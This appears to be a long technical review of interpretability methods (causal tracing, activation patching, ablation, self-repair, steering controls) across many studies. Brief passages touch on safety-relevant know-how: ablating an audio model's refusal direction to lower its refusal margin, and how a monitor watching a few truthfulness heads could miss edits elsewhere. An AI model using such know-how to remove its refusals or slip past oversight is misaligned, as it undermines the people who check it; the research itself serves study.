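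Zhang and Nanda found evidence of interaction between neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL by comparing the effect of restoring them together with the sum of their effects when restored one at a time. With noise corruption and probability as the readout, as in the original study, the peak effect for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the corresponding sum. With other combinations of window size, readout and corruption, it was typically at least 20% higher than the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, so restoring windows had made the localisation look sharper.

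Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. A joint patch may stop corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside the window, which a single-layer patch cannot do. Or the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. The first effect is partly a product of the method, while the second would be a real property of the model.

The readout can also contribute to the excess, because effects that add in log-odds do not add in probability. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 8% after corruption, and restoring each of five layers adds 0.2 to its log-odds. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 9.6%, a gain of 1.6 points, so the five separate gains sum to 8 points. Restoring all five together adds 1.0 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 19.1%, a gain of 11.1 points, or about 1.4 times the sum. The readout cannot explain the whole excess, since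 Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, but the example shows that a window's effect can exceed the sum of its layers' separate effects even if the layers do not cooperate.

The best window also varied between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective MLP window for each prompt, the probability reached 23.6% on average, recovering about 82% of the loss. The best fixed position recovered 35%. Picking the best window after seeing the results inflates the per-prompt figures, but a difference this large suggests that the average peak describes many individual facts poorly.

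### Whether tracing predicts where editing works

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the tracing with ten-layer windows in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, so each full window covered more than a third of the network. The researchers chose which layers to edit by looking for those where holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values made the largest difference.

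*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing indicates a fact is stored, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect with five-layer windows, used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers, and measured how much each edit raised the false answer's probability. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect increased this only to 94.8%.

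Part of the explanation is that the editing test was saturated. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the fact was there, since the ratio of 99% to 96% is about 1.03. There was also little variation in success for tracing to predict.

Saturation does not fully explain the result. The researchers also tried harder editing problems, including erasing a fact and forcing the correct answer from a noisy input like the one in causal tracing. Across these problems and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Editing five layers, to match the five restored in tracing, did not improve the agreement between tracing and editing.

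The paper suggests that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override information from others. It concludes that finding where the model carries information about a fact, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change would best alter its answer. The results therefore count against using tracing to choose a layer to edit or using a successful edit to confirm a tracing result, but they do not show that the tracing results are wrong.

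### How recent papers describe window results

Researchers still use windows in 2026, but some no longer rely on them to choose where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of going from left to right. They restored several layers at once for the original reason, that restoring a single layer has little effect. The tracing peak was in early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as in ordinary language models. They then measured editing success at different layers. Edits worked across a broad range, and the best range overlapped with the tracing peak but didn't match it exactly, so they used these measurements to choose which layers to edit.

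Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) describe their window results more cautiously in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*. They studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts by patching single layers and windows of two or four layers. They expected windows to have larger effects because a window replaces more activations, and they interpret a larger effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same work. They base their conclusions on the order in which different kinds of information lose their effect with depth, which was similar for windows and single layers.

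Papers that cite results from windowed edits can omit the caution about windows. Zhu and colleagues, citing Meng and colleagues, write that factual recall "concentrates in narrow MLP bands", and contrast this with the "wideband" they found for misleading text. They found the wideband, layers 12 to 17 in one model and 14 to 20 in another, by patching one layer at a time, whereas the narrow band comes from ten-layer windows. Factual recall may well involve fewer layers than the effect of misleading text, but the two measurements are not comparable.

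### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Narrowing an edit to a few sites does not always solve the problem. In Wang and Veitch's experiment on Alpaca-7B, the 16 heads chosen with a probe largely lost their advantage over random heads once training had optimised the edits. The experiment used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Judge models scored each answer for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main measure was the product of the two averages, so evasive answers scored poorly.

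Wang and Veitch took their first edit from earlier work. For each head, it adds the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false answers, scaled by how much its output naturally varies in that direction. They applied the edit to the selected heads and to 16 random sets of 16 heads, at a range of strengths. The selected heads did significantly better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

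A localisation claim needs a matched comparison, and this one was biased against the random heads. The experimenters chose heads where true and false answers were easy to separate, then built the edit from the same separation. At a head where the two classes barely differ, the difference between their averages is mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because their edits were poor, and a small p-value cannot rule this out.

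To remove the handicap, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones, up to a threshold. In simplified notation, the edit changes the residual stream r after a layer to

r + (a·o) Σ W(h)b(h)

Here o is the combined output of all 32 heads in the layer, b(h) is the vector that the edit adds at head h, and W(h) is the matrix through which that head writes to the residual stream. The dot product a·o sets the edit's strength. Training adjusts a and b, but b(h) must be zero for every head outside the chosen set.

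Some of the random sets that now matched the selected heads had appeared to have no effect with the first edit. Wang and Veitch then tested single heads, in case sets of 16 left too much freedom, but 5 of the 24 heads they drew still matched an edit trained on every head in the model.

### Flexible edits can saturate a test too

The single-head results help explain why sets of 16 did so well. Suppose a fraction q of all heads can each produce the behaviour with a trained edit, and adding more heads never does harm. A random set of k heads then succeeds with a probability of at least about

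1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

since it needs only one such head. The table gives this probability for three values of q, the last of which is the observed rate of 5/24.

| Share of heads that work alone | 1 head | 4 heads | 16 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 21% | 21% | 61% | 98% | over 99% |

At the observed rate, about 98% of random 16-head sets should be able to succeed. Even if the selected heads were certain to succeed, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.02. The estimate is rough, because it comes from 24 heads and training may not find the best edit for every set. Still, it shows that a test can saturate either because more sites are edited, which increases k, or because the edit is more flexible, which increases q. A 16-head test can be informative with a fixed steering vector, since few random heads may work, but it may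 be almost uninformative with a trained edit at the same heads.

The trained edit was also less local than "single-head" suggests. Wang and Veitch restricted b, but not a, to the chosen head, so the edit's strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. For one head, b(h) contains 128 numbers, while a contains 4,096. The edit could therefore read information from the whole layer and use the chosen head only to write to the residual stream. Such an edit depends little on what that head normally computes. Wang and Veitch note that the strength could also be constant, but they wanted the best edit possible at each location. Repeating the test with a constant strength would show how much of the success depended on reading from the other heads.

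### What the truthfulness result refutes

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that a location encodes a behaviour. That conclusion fits the 16-head test better than the single-head test, in which 5 of 24 random heads matched the full edit. If an edit at the true location would succeed with probability 0.95, a success at one head has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/(5/24), or about 4.6. This is moderate evidence, but far too weak to single out one head among 1,024. If exactly one head is the location and all are equally likely beforehand, a success raises a head's probability from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

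The experiment does refute one kind of localisation claim, that truthfulness in Alpaca-7B can be controlled only through the selected heads. If the rate of 5 in 24 holds across the model, roughly 200 heads would each work alone. Someone who watches only a small set of heads to keep a model truthful could therefore miss a change elsewhere that alters its answers.

The experiment leaves open whether the unedited model relies on the selected heads when it answers truthfully. To test that, the experimenters would have had to remove or replace the heads' normal outputs and check whether truthfulness fell more than after the same change at random heads. They only added new signals, which a head can pass on even if it never normally carries them.

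The selected heads may also differ from random ones. Trained edits to them gave slightly better multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers, than trained edits to random heads. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they do not consider this rigorous evidence. They also say that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". The experiment supports this only if localisation means exclusive control, and it covers only one behaviour in one older model.

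### When a joint patch is the right test

Patching many components is appropriate when the claim concerns many components. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit of 20 heads in a 144-head model is sufficient for a task. One test leaves those 20 heads alone, replaces the outputs of the other 124 with activations from unrelated prompts, and checks whether the model can still do the task. The large number of edits makes this test stricter, because if the claim is false, the patch probably disrupts a head that the model needs. If we invent probabilities of success of 0.80 when the claim is true and 0.02 when it is false, success has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of the claim.

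Such a test can still saturate, since a circuit that contains nearly the whole model will pass easily. A failure can come from collapse instead of a missing head. A success shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that every part of it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore treats a pattern of results as strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

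A joint patch is also informative when the expected answer is one that neither patch could produce alone. Niu and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can combine the height of a bar from one chart with the axis scale from another. Suppose the original chart shows a bar with a value of 20. A second chart has a taller bar, with a value of 25, and a third has the original bar but doubled axis numbers, so the bar's value is 40. The experimenters patched the bar's activations from the second chart and the axis activations from the third into the run on the original. A model that combines them should answer 50, which is not the correct answer for any of the three charts.

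InternVL3.5-8B preferred the combined answer to the three alternatives in 99.6% of 500 such cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 90.8%. A model that used only one of the patches would have favoured 25 or 40, so these rates would be very unlikely if the models could not combine the two patches. The experiment covered only charts that both models could already read correctly.

Joint edits can even help with attribution if only one group of edited sites differs between them. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues swapped two entries in a chart's legend, which changed the correct answer, and then restored the legend's original activations at one layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this recovered 0.967 of the original preference between the two answers. They then also reset some activations at a deeper layer to their values from the swapped chart. Resetting the words in the prompt that name the data series reduced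 the recovery to 0.541. Resetting the words that name the bar's category reduced it only to 0.932, and resetting the bar itself had no effect. Only the second group of sites changed between these runs, so the researchers could attribute the difference in recovery to it.

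## What single-site tests miss and what joint tests add

Editing one site per run makes saturation less likely and avoids having to divide an effect among many layers. But it only measures what a site does while the other sites work normally. A site that looks unimportant in this test can still be essential once another site has changed.

### Redundant and cooperating sites

Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B. In one model it needs at least one of them (A OR B), and in another it needs both (A AND B). The table shows whether the behaviour occurs (1) or not (0).

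| Head A | Head B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 |
| removed | intact | 1 | 0 |
| intact | removed | 1 | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 |

In the OR model, an experimenter who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters. In the AND model, the experimenter would credit each head with the full effect, so the credits would add up to twice the total effect. The interaction between the heads is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 in the OR model and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 in the AND model. If the heads' contributions add, it is 0.

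Restoring heads in a corrupted run has the opposite blind spot, so running both tests would find both heads in either model. But both tests would fail if the behaviour required (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Removing any one head leaves the other pair working, and restoring any one head completes neither pair, so all four heads score zero on both tests.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found OR, AND and additive patterns in the "Mary and John" task. The OR patterns usually linked components in nearby layers, while the AND patterns almost always combined components with different functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, on the same task, single-site patching either missed components whose importance depended on the state of others or inflated their scores.

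### Self-repair

Some redundancy appears only after an intervention, when later components change their output in response to the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early demonstration, found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and might be expected to produce the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a compensation of about 70% from this work. At that rate, a head that contributes 1 to a logit appears to contribute only 0.3 when ablated.

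The name movers in GPT-2 small are the other classic example. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three main name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

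To check whether the backups' response had preserved the answer, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Their method for finding backups ablates each head in the intact model and again with the name movers removed. The head's score is the second effect minus the first. For example, a head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.30 scores 0.28, while one whose effect is 0.30 both times scores 0. The score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation.

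The AUROC fell to 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so damage in general did not produce this result. The method worked less well outside this circuit. In 12 further tests, the score usually correlated positively with each head's contribution to repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Backups that were already active

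A head that compensates after an ablation may already have been active before it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many such components are counterweights, which always oppose a signal but oppose it less when the signal shrinks.

They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value for the opposite answer. They modelled the contribution of a later component r as

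E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the part that does not depend on the neurons and γ measures how r responds to them. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 after the signal has gone. An experimenter who saw only these two values could think that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same straight line throughout.

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91. This supports a gradual response over an abrupt one, though other smooth curves might fit as well. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads tested on the "Mary and John" task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the backups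 were already active as a group, contributing 0.57 before any ablation.

The amount of apparent repair therefore depends on how an experimenter removes the signal. They can zero a neuron, replace its activation with an average or swap in its value from another prompt. These methods change the activation by different amounts, so the same site can look more or less important depending on the method.

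In models with two main neurons, changing both at once moved the later components more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when only one neuron is changed, the other keeps carrying part of the signal.

### Sets that do more than their members

Some steering vectors fade unless an experimenter adds them at several layers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the residual stream and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. Adding a vector only at layer 8 changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not affect the rating. When they steered at layers 7 to 14, the change persisted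 to the output.

The paper attributes the fading to self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related mechanism in unedited models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, adjacent layers partly reversed each other's contributions, and the average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the pattern cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

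The fading also depended on the vector. Bigelow and colleagues found that a difference-of-averages vector worked at a single layer, so the probe vector's failure did not show that single-layer steering was impossible. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one layer at the same strength. A fairer test would add the same total amount at one layer as across the eight.

A study of weight edits gives a clearer case of cooperation between layers. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, a method that inserts facts by changing five MLP layers. He then tested the model on facts he had not edited, measuring whether it preferred its remembered answer or one from a supplied document, and how strongly. The edits reduced the spread of this preference to 0.62 of its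 original value, so the model distinguished less between cases.

Anand saved the change to each layer and applied different subsets to the original model. Applying any one layer's change alone left the spread at 0.97 to 1.03 times its original value. The five separate reductions added up to about 0.03, but applying all five changes together reduced the spread by 0.38. Leaving out any one layer raised the spread to between 0.79 and 0.85, undoing about half of the reduction. If the layers contributed equally and independently, leaving one out would undo only a fifth.

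The size of the combined change does not explain this, because random changes of matching size in the same layers left the spread at 0.98. Collapse is also an unlikely explanation, because MMLU fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. A study that edited one layer at a time would have found almost nothing, even though leaving any layer out of the combined change made a large difference.

A lack of single-site effects does not prove that layers cooperate. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) ran LLaMA-2 13B on questions followed by either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. He patched the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored. The average recovery was close to zero at all depths. Mistral 7B showed a small effect on one category of question, but the effect varied too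 much to identify a layer. Marín does not conclude that the processing is distributed, because the test could have missed a local mechanism.

The patches themselves are also open to doubt. The two runs differ only in their last token, which cannot affect earlier tokens, so replacing its whole residual stream at any layer should reproduce the correct run's output exactly, with a recovery of 1. Marín excluded a third model because it recovered fully at every layer, including the first, but the procedure as described should produce that result. That model's average recovery of 1.38 on one category does indicate some other error. The near-zero results in the other two models may mean that the patches did not take effect, so these results are poor evidence for either a local or a distributed mechanism.

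### Eight layers of an audio model

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* shows how the choice of layers in a joint test affects what the test can establish. The researchers gave the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-Omni spoken versions of harmful and benign requests. At each tested layer, they found the direction that separated harmful from benign requests. They then removed this direction at every token, rescaled the activations to their original length and measured the refusal margin, the readout based on the first output token. Without an edit, the average margin on the harmful test requests was 6.85.

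| Direction removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together, each with its own direction | −6.01 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together, random directions | −0.01 |

The joint effect does not look like collapse, because removing random directions from the same eight layers barely changed the margin. However, a random direction usually contains very little of an activation, so removing it is a smaller change. The control is therefore stronger evidence against damage from the number of edits than against damage from their size.

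A further test supports the claim that the direction has a specific effect at layer 16. After removing the direction, the researchers restored each prompt's original value along it, which recovered 95% of the lost margin. Doing the same with a random direction recovered none of it.

The small effect at layer 8 could be due to self-repair. If so, ablating several layers together should have a large effect even though each has little effect alone. The joint result appears to fit this prediction, but the set includes layer 14, which had a substantial effect alone, and layer 15, which lies in the range where single-layer effects were largest (layers 15 to 18). These two layers could account for the whole −6.01, so the test does not show whether the earlier layers contributed anything. The study acknowledges the problem with layer 15.

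A better test would remove the directions at layers 8 to 13 together and compare the result with removing each one alone. A large joint effect and small single effects would indicate that the layers compensate for one another. Extending the removal to layer 14 and then to layer 15 would show how much each contributes to the original result.

The large values are also partly due to the benign prompts, which followed fixed templates. With more natural benign prompts, the effect shrank to −1.79 at layer 16 and −0.03 at layer 8. The layers still differed, but −7.10 does not measure harmfulness alone.

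### Interactions that single-site patches cannot reach

Kadu and colleagues explain geometrically what single-site patching misses. Suppose site A feeds site B, and their outputs are single numbers, a and b, with values a₀ and b₀ in the unpatched run. Suppose also that b depends on a along a straight line, b = ma + c.

If an experimenter patches A, the model recomputes B and the pair stays on the line b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches B, A keeps its original value and the pair stays on the line a = a₀. Single-site patches can therefore only reach points on these two lines, whatever values the experimenter tries.

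Now suppose two hypotheses about the readout differ by a polynomial p(a, b). Single-site patches cannot distinguish them if p is zero on both lines. To find every such p, first divide it by a − a₀:

p(a, b) = (a − a₀)q(a, b) + r(b)

On the line a = a₀ the first term vanishes, so p can be zero there only if r(b) is zero for every b. On the line b = ma + c, the remaining product must also be zero. This requires q to be zero wherever b = ma + c, so q must contain the factor b − ma − c. Every invisible difference is therefore a multiple of

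(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

For example, let a₀ = 1, m = 2 and c = 0, so b₀ = 2. One hypothesis predicts a readout of a + b, and the other predicts a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a). Patching only A to 3 changes B to 6, and both hypotheses predict 9. Patching only B to 5 leaves A at 1, and both predict 6. But when A is set to 3 and B to 5 together, the first predicts 8 and the second predicts 6.

The number of coefficients that single-site tests leave undetermined grows quickly with the number of sites. A cubic polynomial in two variables, one for each site, has 10 coefficients. Varying one site at a time gives two lines, each of which determines four numbers. Because the lines share one point, together they determine only 7 coefficients, leaving 3 (30%) unknown. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and single-site tests determine 16, leaving 71.4% unknown.

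These figures assume that the connections are exactly linear. Real networks also contain normalisation and attention, which make the connections nonlinear and leave fewer interactions invisible. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and no cubic interaction was completely invisible to single-site patching. But in 171 of the runs, joint patches would have made the interaction above more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square. This result shows how easily an experiment could detect the interaction, not whether the models contain it.

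### Measuring an interaction directly

An experimenter can measure the interaction with four readouts. Let Y(u, v) be the readout when A has value u and B has value v. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀) − Y(a₀, v) + Y(a₀, b₀)

T is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has also changed. In the numerical example, T is 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 under the first hypothesis and 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6 under the second.

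Kadu and colleagues measured T in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Site A was a head that directs the name movers' attention, and site B was a name mover. In the median run, the root mean square of T over the tested values was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. T could be larger for single combinations, and the largest value in each run had a median of 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, T stayed within the researchers' preset limits for all eight sentence templates. They still call the result exploratory, because the values for control heads were mostly too close to numerical noise for a comparison.

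This near-additivity is compatible with the strong self-repair in the same task because the two studies measured interactions between different components under different interventions. Kadu and colleagues held the name mover's output fixed, so they did not test how the first head changes what the name mover writes. They also did not remove all the name movers to see how the backups responded.

A drawback of joint patching is that it can impose a pair of values that the model would never produce. When an experimenter patches only A, the model still computes B in response. In the example, B would become 6 when A is 3, but the joint patch forces it to 5. A large T could therefore come from a hidden pathway. Taking both values from the same source run avoids an unnatural pair, but the pair may still not fit the rest of the run it is patched into.

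### Designs that keep joint edits readable

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which usually changes one component at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to test a proposed circuit. A useful intermediate design is to edit each site alone, then all the sites together, then all but one, leaving out each site in turn. With eight sites, this takes 17 runs, while testing every possible subset takes 255.

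The table shows the share of the behaviour that ablation would remove in each of four simple arrangements of four sites.

| Arrangement | One site ablated | All but one ablated | All ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site does everything | 1 for that site, 0 for the others | 0 if that site is spared, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Sites contribute equally | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Any one site is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
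| Every site is needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More complicated arrangements can still produce identical results. If the behaviour needs (A OR B) AND (C OR D), ablating any one site does nothing and ablating any three destroys it. The same is true if the behaviour needs any three of the four sites. Ablating pairs would distinguish the two, because only the first arrangement survives the loss of both A and C.

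Experimenters can see where an effect appears by testing nested sets, which add one site at a time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M in this way. As more heads were removed, backup heads responded more strongly. Heads that normally suppress the predicted token suppressed it less, and had almost stopped doing so by the tenth removal. A single ablation would have shown only one point in this change. The order of removal matters because a redundant site appears unimportant while its partner is present but essential once the partner is gone. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the removals in several orders.

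In steering experiments, the total dose needs to stay fixed as the number of layers changes. Dividing the strength by the number of layers achieves this if all the vectors point the same way. Similarly, comparisons of joint and single-site patches need to cover the same range of values. Kadu and colleagues initially found that joint patches seemed to constrain some interactions less well than single-site patches in 105 of 185 runs. Their single-site patches had covered a wider range of values, and the number fell to 9 after they matched the ranges.

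A joint random baseline applies the same operation to the same number of sites, but with random directions or at randomly chosen sites. The audio study, for example, used random directions. How closely the baseline must match the edit in depth and size is a separate problem.

The most direct test of self-repair is to hold a suspected backup at its original output during an ablation, as Gong and colleagues did. If the damage grows when the backup cannot respond, its response was protecting the behaviour. The other designs can show that sites are redundant, but not whether later sites changed in response to the ablation.

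### Criteria for a whole circuit

Researchers judge localisation claims about circuits by criteria that go beyond single-site effects. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour with everything else ablated. It is complete if it also responds to further damage as the full model does. It is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a circuit contains the name movers but not their backups. It may solve the task perfectly on its own, yet fail when an experimenter removes the name movers, while the full model continues to work. Gong and colleagues measure incompleteness as

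D(C) = |r(full model) − r(C)|

where r is the drop in the readout after removing a chosen set of heads. If the full model loses 0.3 and the circuit loses 0.8, D is 0.5. In GPT-2 small, the circuit without backups had a D of 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest scores on their test lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50.

A low D does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed reduced D further, to 0.18. But removing these heads with the name movers changed the logit difference differently from removing the known backups with them, with a gap of 1.71. The gap was 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for the heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' score, so even their selection matched the known backups only roughly.

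Redundancy also makes it harder to test whether a circuit is minimal, because two heads that can replace each other both seem unnecessary when removed one at a time. Experimenters therefore have to retest each head after removing its possible substitutes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually claim only that a circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest possible.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria of this kind into statistical tests of preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model matched the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

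One joint test compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) made the test stricter by using larger random circuits. Its circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained 0.4% of the model's components but was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model.

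Beating random circuits of equal size is a low standard if a task depends on a few specific heads. Suppose a model has 144 heads and three of them are essential. A random circuit of 20 heads contains all three about 0.2% of the time, so almost every random circuit will fail. A proposed circuit can pass the comparison by including those three heads, even if the other 17 do nothing.

Comparing selected components with other plausible ones is a more demanding test than comparing them with random ones. Gong and colleagues used their method to complete circuits for repeating earlier text in eight other models. The heads they selected did better than random heads in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest heads for the same function in only five.

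## Controls that tie an effect to the chosen site

A specificity control is a comparison run that tests whether an effect comes from the chosen site or direction rather than from disturbance in general. Any edit of the same size might have changed the behaviour, the same edit might have worked in any late layer, or the chosen heads might produce larger outputs than other heads. A control can rule out one of these explanations only if it shares the relevant property with the original edit, so experimenters usually need several.

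### Random directions at the same site

If removing a direction at one layer abolishes a behaviour, removing any other direction there might have done the same. Researchers usually test this with random directions, but a random direction is a weak control because it captures so little of an activation. For a random unit vector u in d dimensions, the squared cosine between u and any fixed direction averages 1/d, because its squared cosines with d orthogonal axes add up to 1 and are equal on average. Removing u therefore removes, on average, 1/d of an activation's squared length and 1/d of the variance at the site, which is 0.024% with 4,096 dimensions.

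Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared removing a concept's direction with removing a random one in 29 language models with widths (d) from 512 to 5,120 dimensions. For each of 17 concepts, such as negation and urgency, Henry computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on sentences without the concept from the average on sentences that express it. Removing this direction reduced the final-layer separation between the two kinds of sentence by 66.3% on average. Removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%, which is within the range of 1/d for these models (0.02% to 0.195%).

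Removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions in all 472 comparisons, so the effect was not one that removing any direction would produce. The comparisons exclude 21 cases in which removing the concept direction had not reduced the separation. The median ratio of the concept direction's effect to that of the random directions was about 2,550, but this mostly reflects the size of the models. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio, because it halves the effect of a random direction. Random directions also had almost no effect in the audio refusal experiment, as expected from this scaling.

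Random directions are a weak control for steering too, even when they are as long as the steering vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any particular direction. If it is 20 units long, it moves the activation only about 0.3 units along that direction. A random vector could therefore leave the behaviour unchanged even if dozens of meaningful directions would have changed it.

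A random direction can have a larger effect when the readout depends on a long generated text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*) had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code and held the activation's component along a probe direction at its average value throughout each response. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while each of five random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases (p = 0.051). Two unedited runs produced identical text, so variation between runs cannot explain the changes. A small edit may change one early word and, as a result, everything after it. Without the random directions, all 15 changes would have looked specific to the probe direction.

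### Structured directions of equal length

A stronger control uses directions that have a meaning in the model and scales them to the length of the original vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. They gave the models ten examples of a task followed by a query. They shuffled the examples' outputs, so that an English word might appear beside the wrong Spanish word, and tried to restore the correct answer by steering at the last token.

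They tested one layer and one task in each of two models. Llama translated English to Spanish, and Qwen converted present tense to past. For each edit, they measured the gain in the log-probability margin between the correct answer and an alternative. They divided this gain by the gain from replacing the last token's activations, at the chosen layer and all later ones, with those from the unshuffled prompt.

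| Edit at the last token | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unshuffled activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Unshuffled activation at the chosen layer only | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Structured directions as long as the steering vector | −0.316 to 0.085 (including random) | 0.612 to 0.665 |
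| Random direction as long as the steering vector | within the range above | 0.175 |

In Qwen, the steering vector had three times the effect of the random direction, but the three structured directions had slightly larger effects than the steering vector. With only a random control, the steering vector's effect would have looked specific. Two of the structured directions were differences between unshuffled and shuffled activations from the same task, so their success is not surprising. The third was the function vector of another task, which should not have helped if the effect depended on information about tenses.

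In Llama, none of the comparison directions had an effect close to the steering vector's, so the vector's length alone does not explain its effect. But the vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled activations, and in Qwen it was 77 times as long. Shortening it to the length of that typical difference removed nearly all of its effect. The control therefore supports the claim that this direction is special in Llama, but not the claim that the model normally does the task by moving along it.

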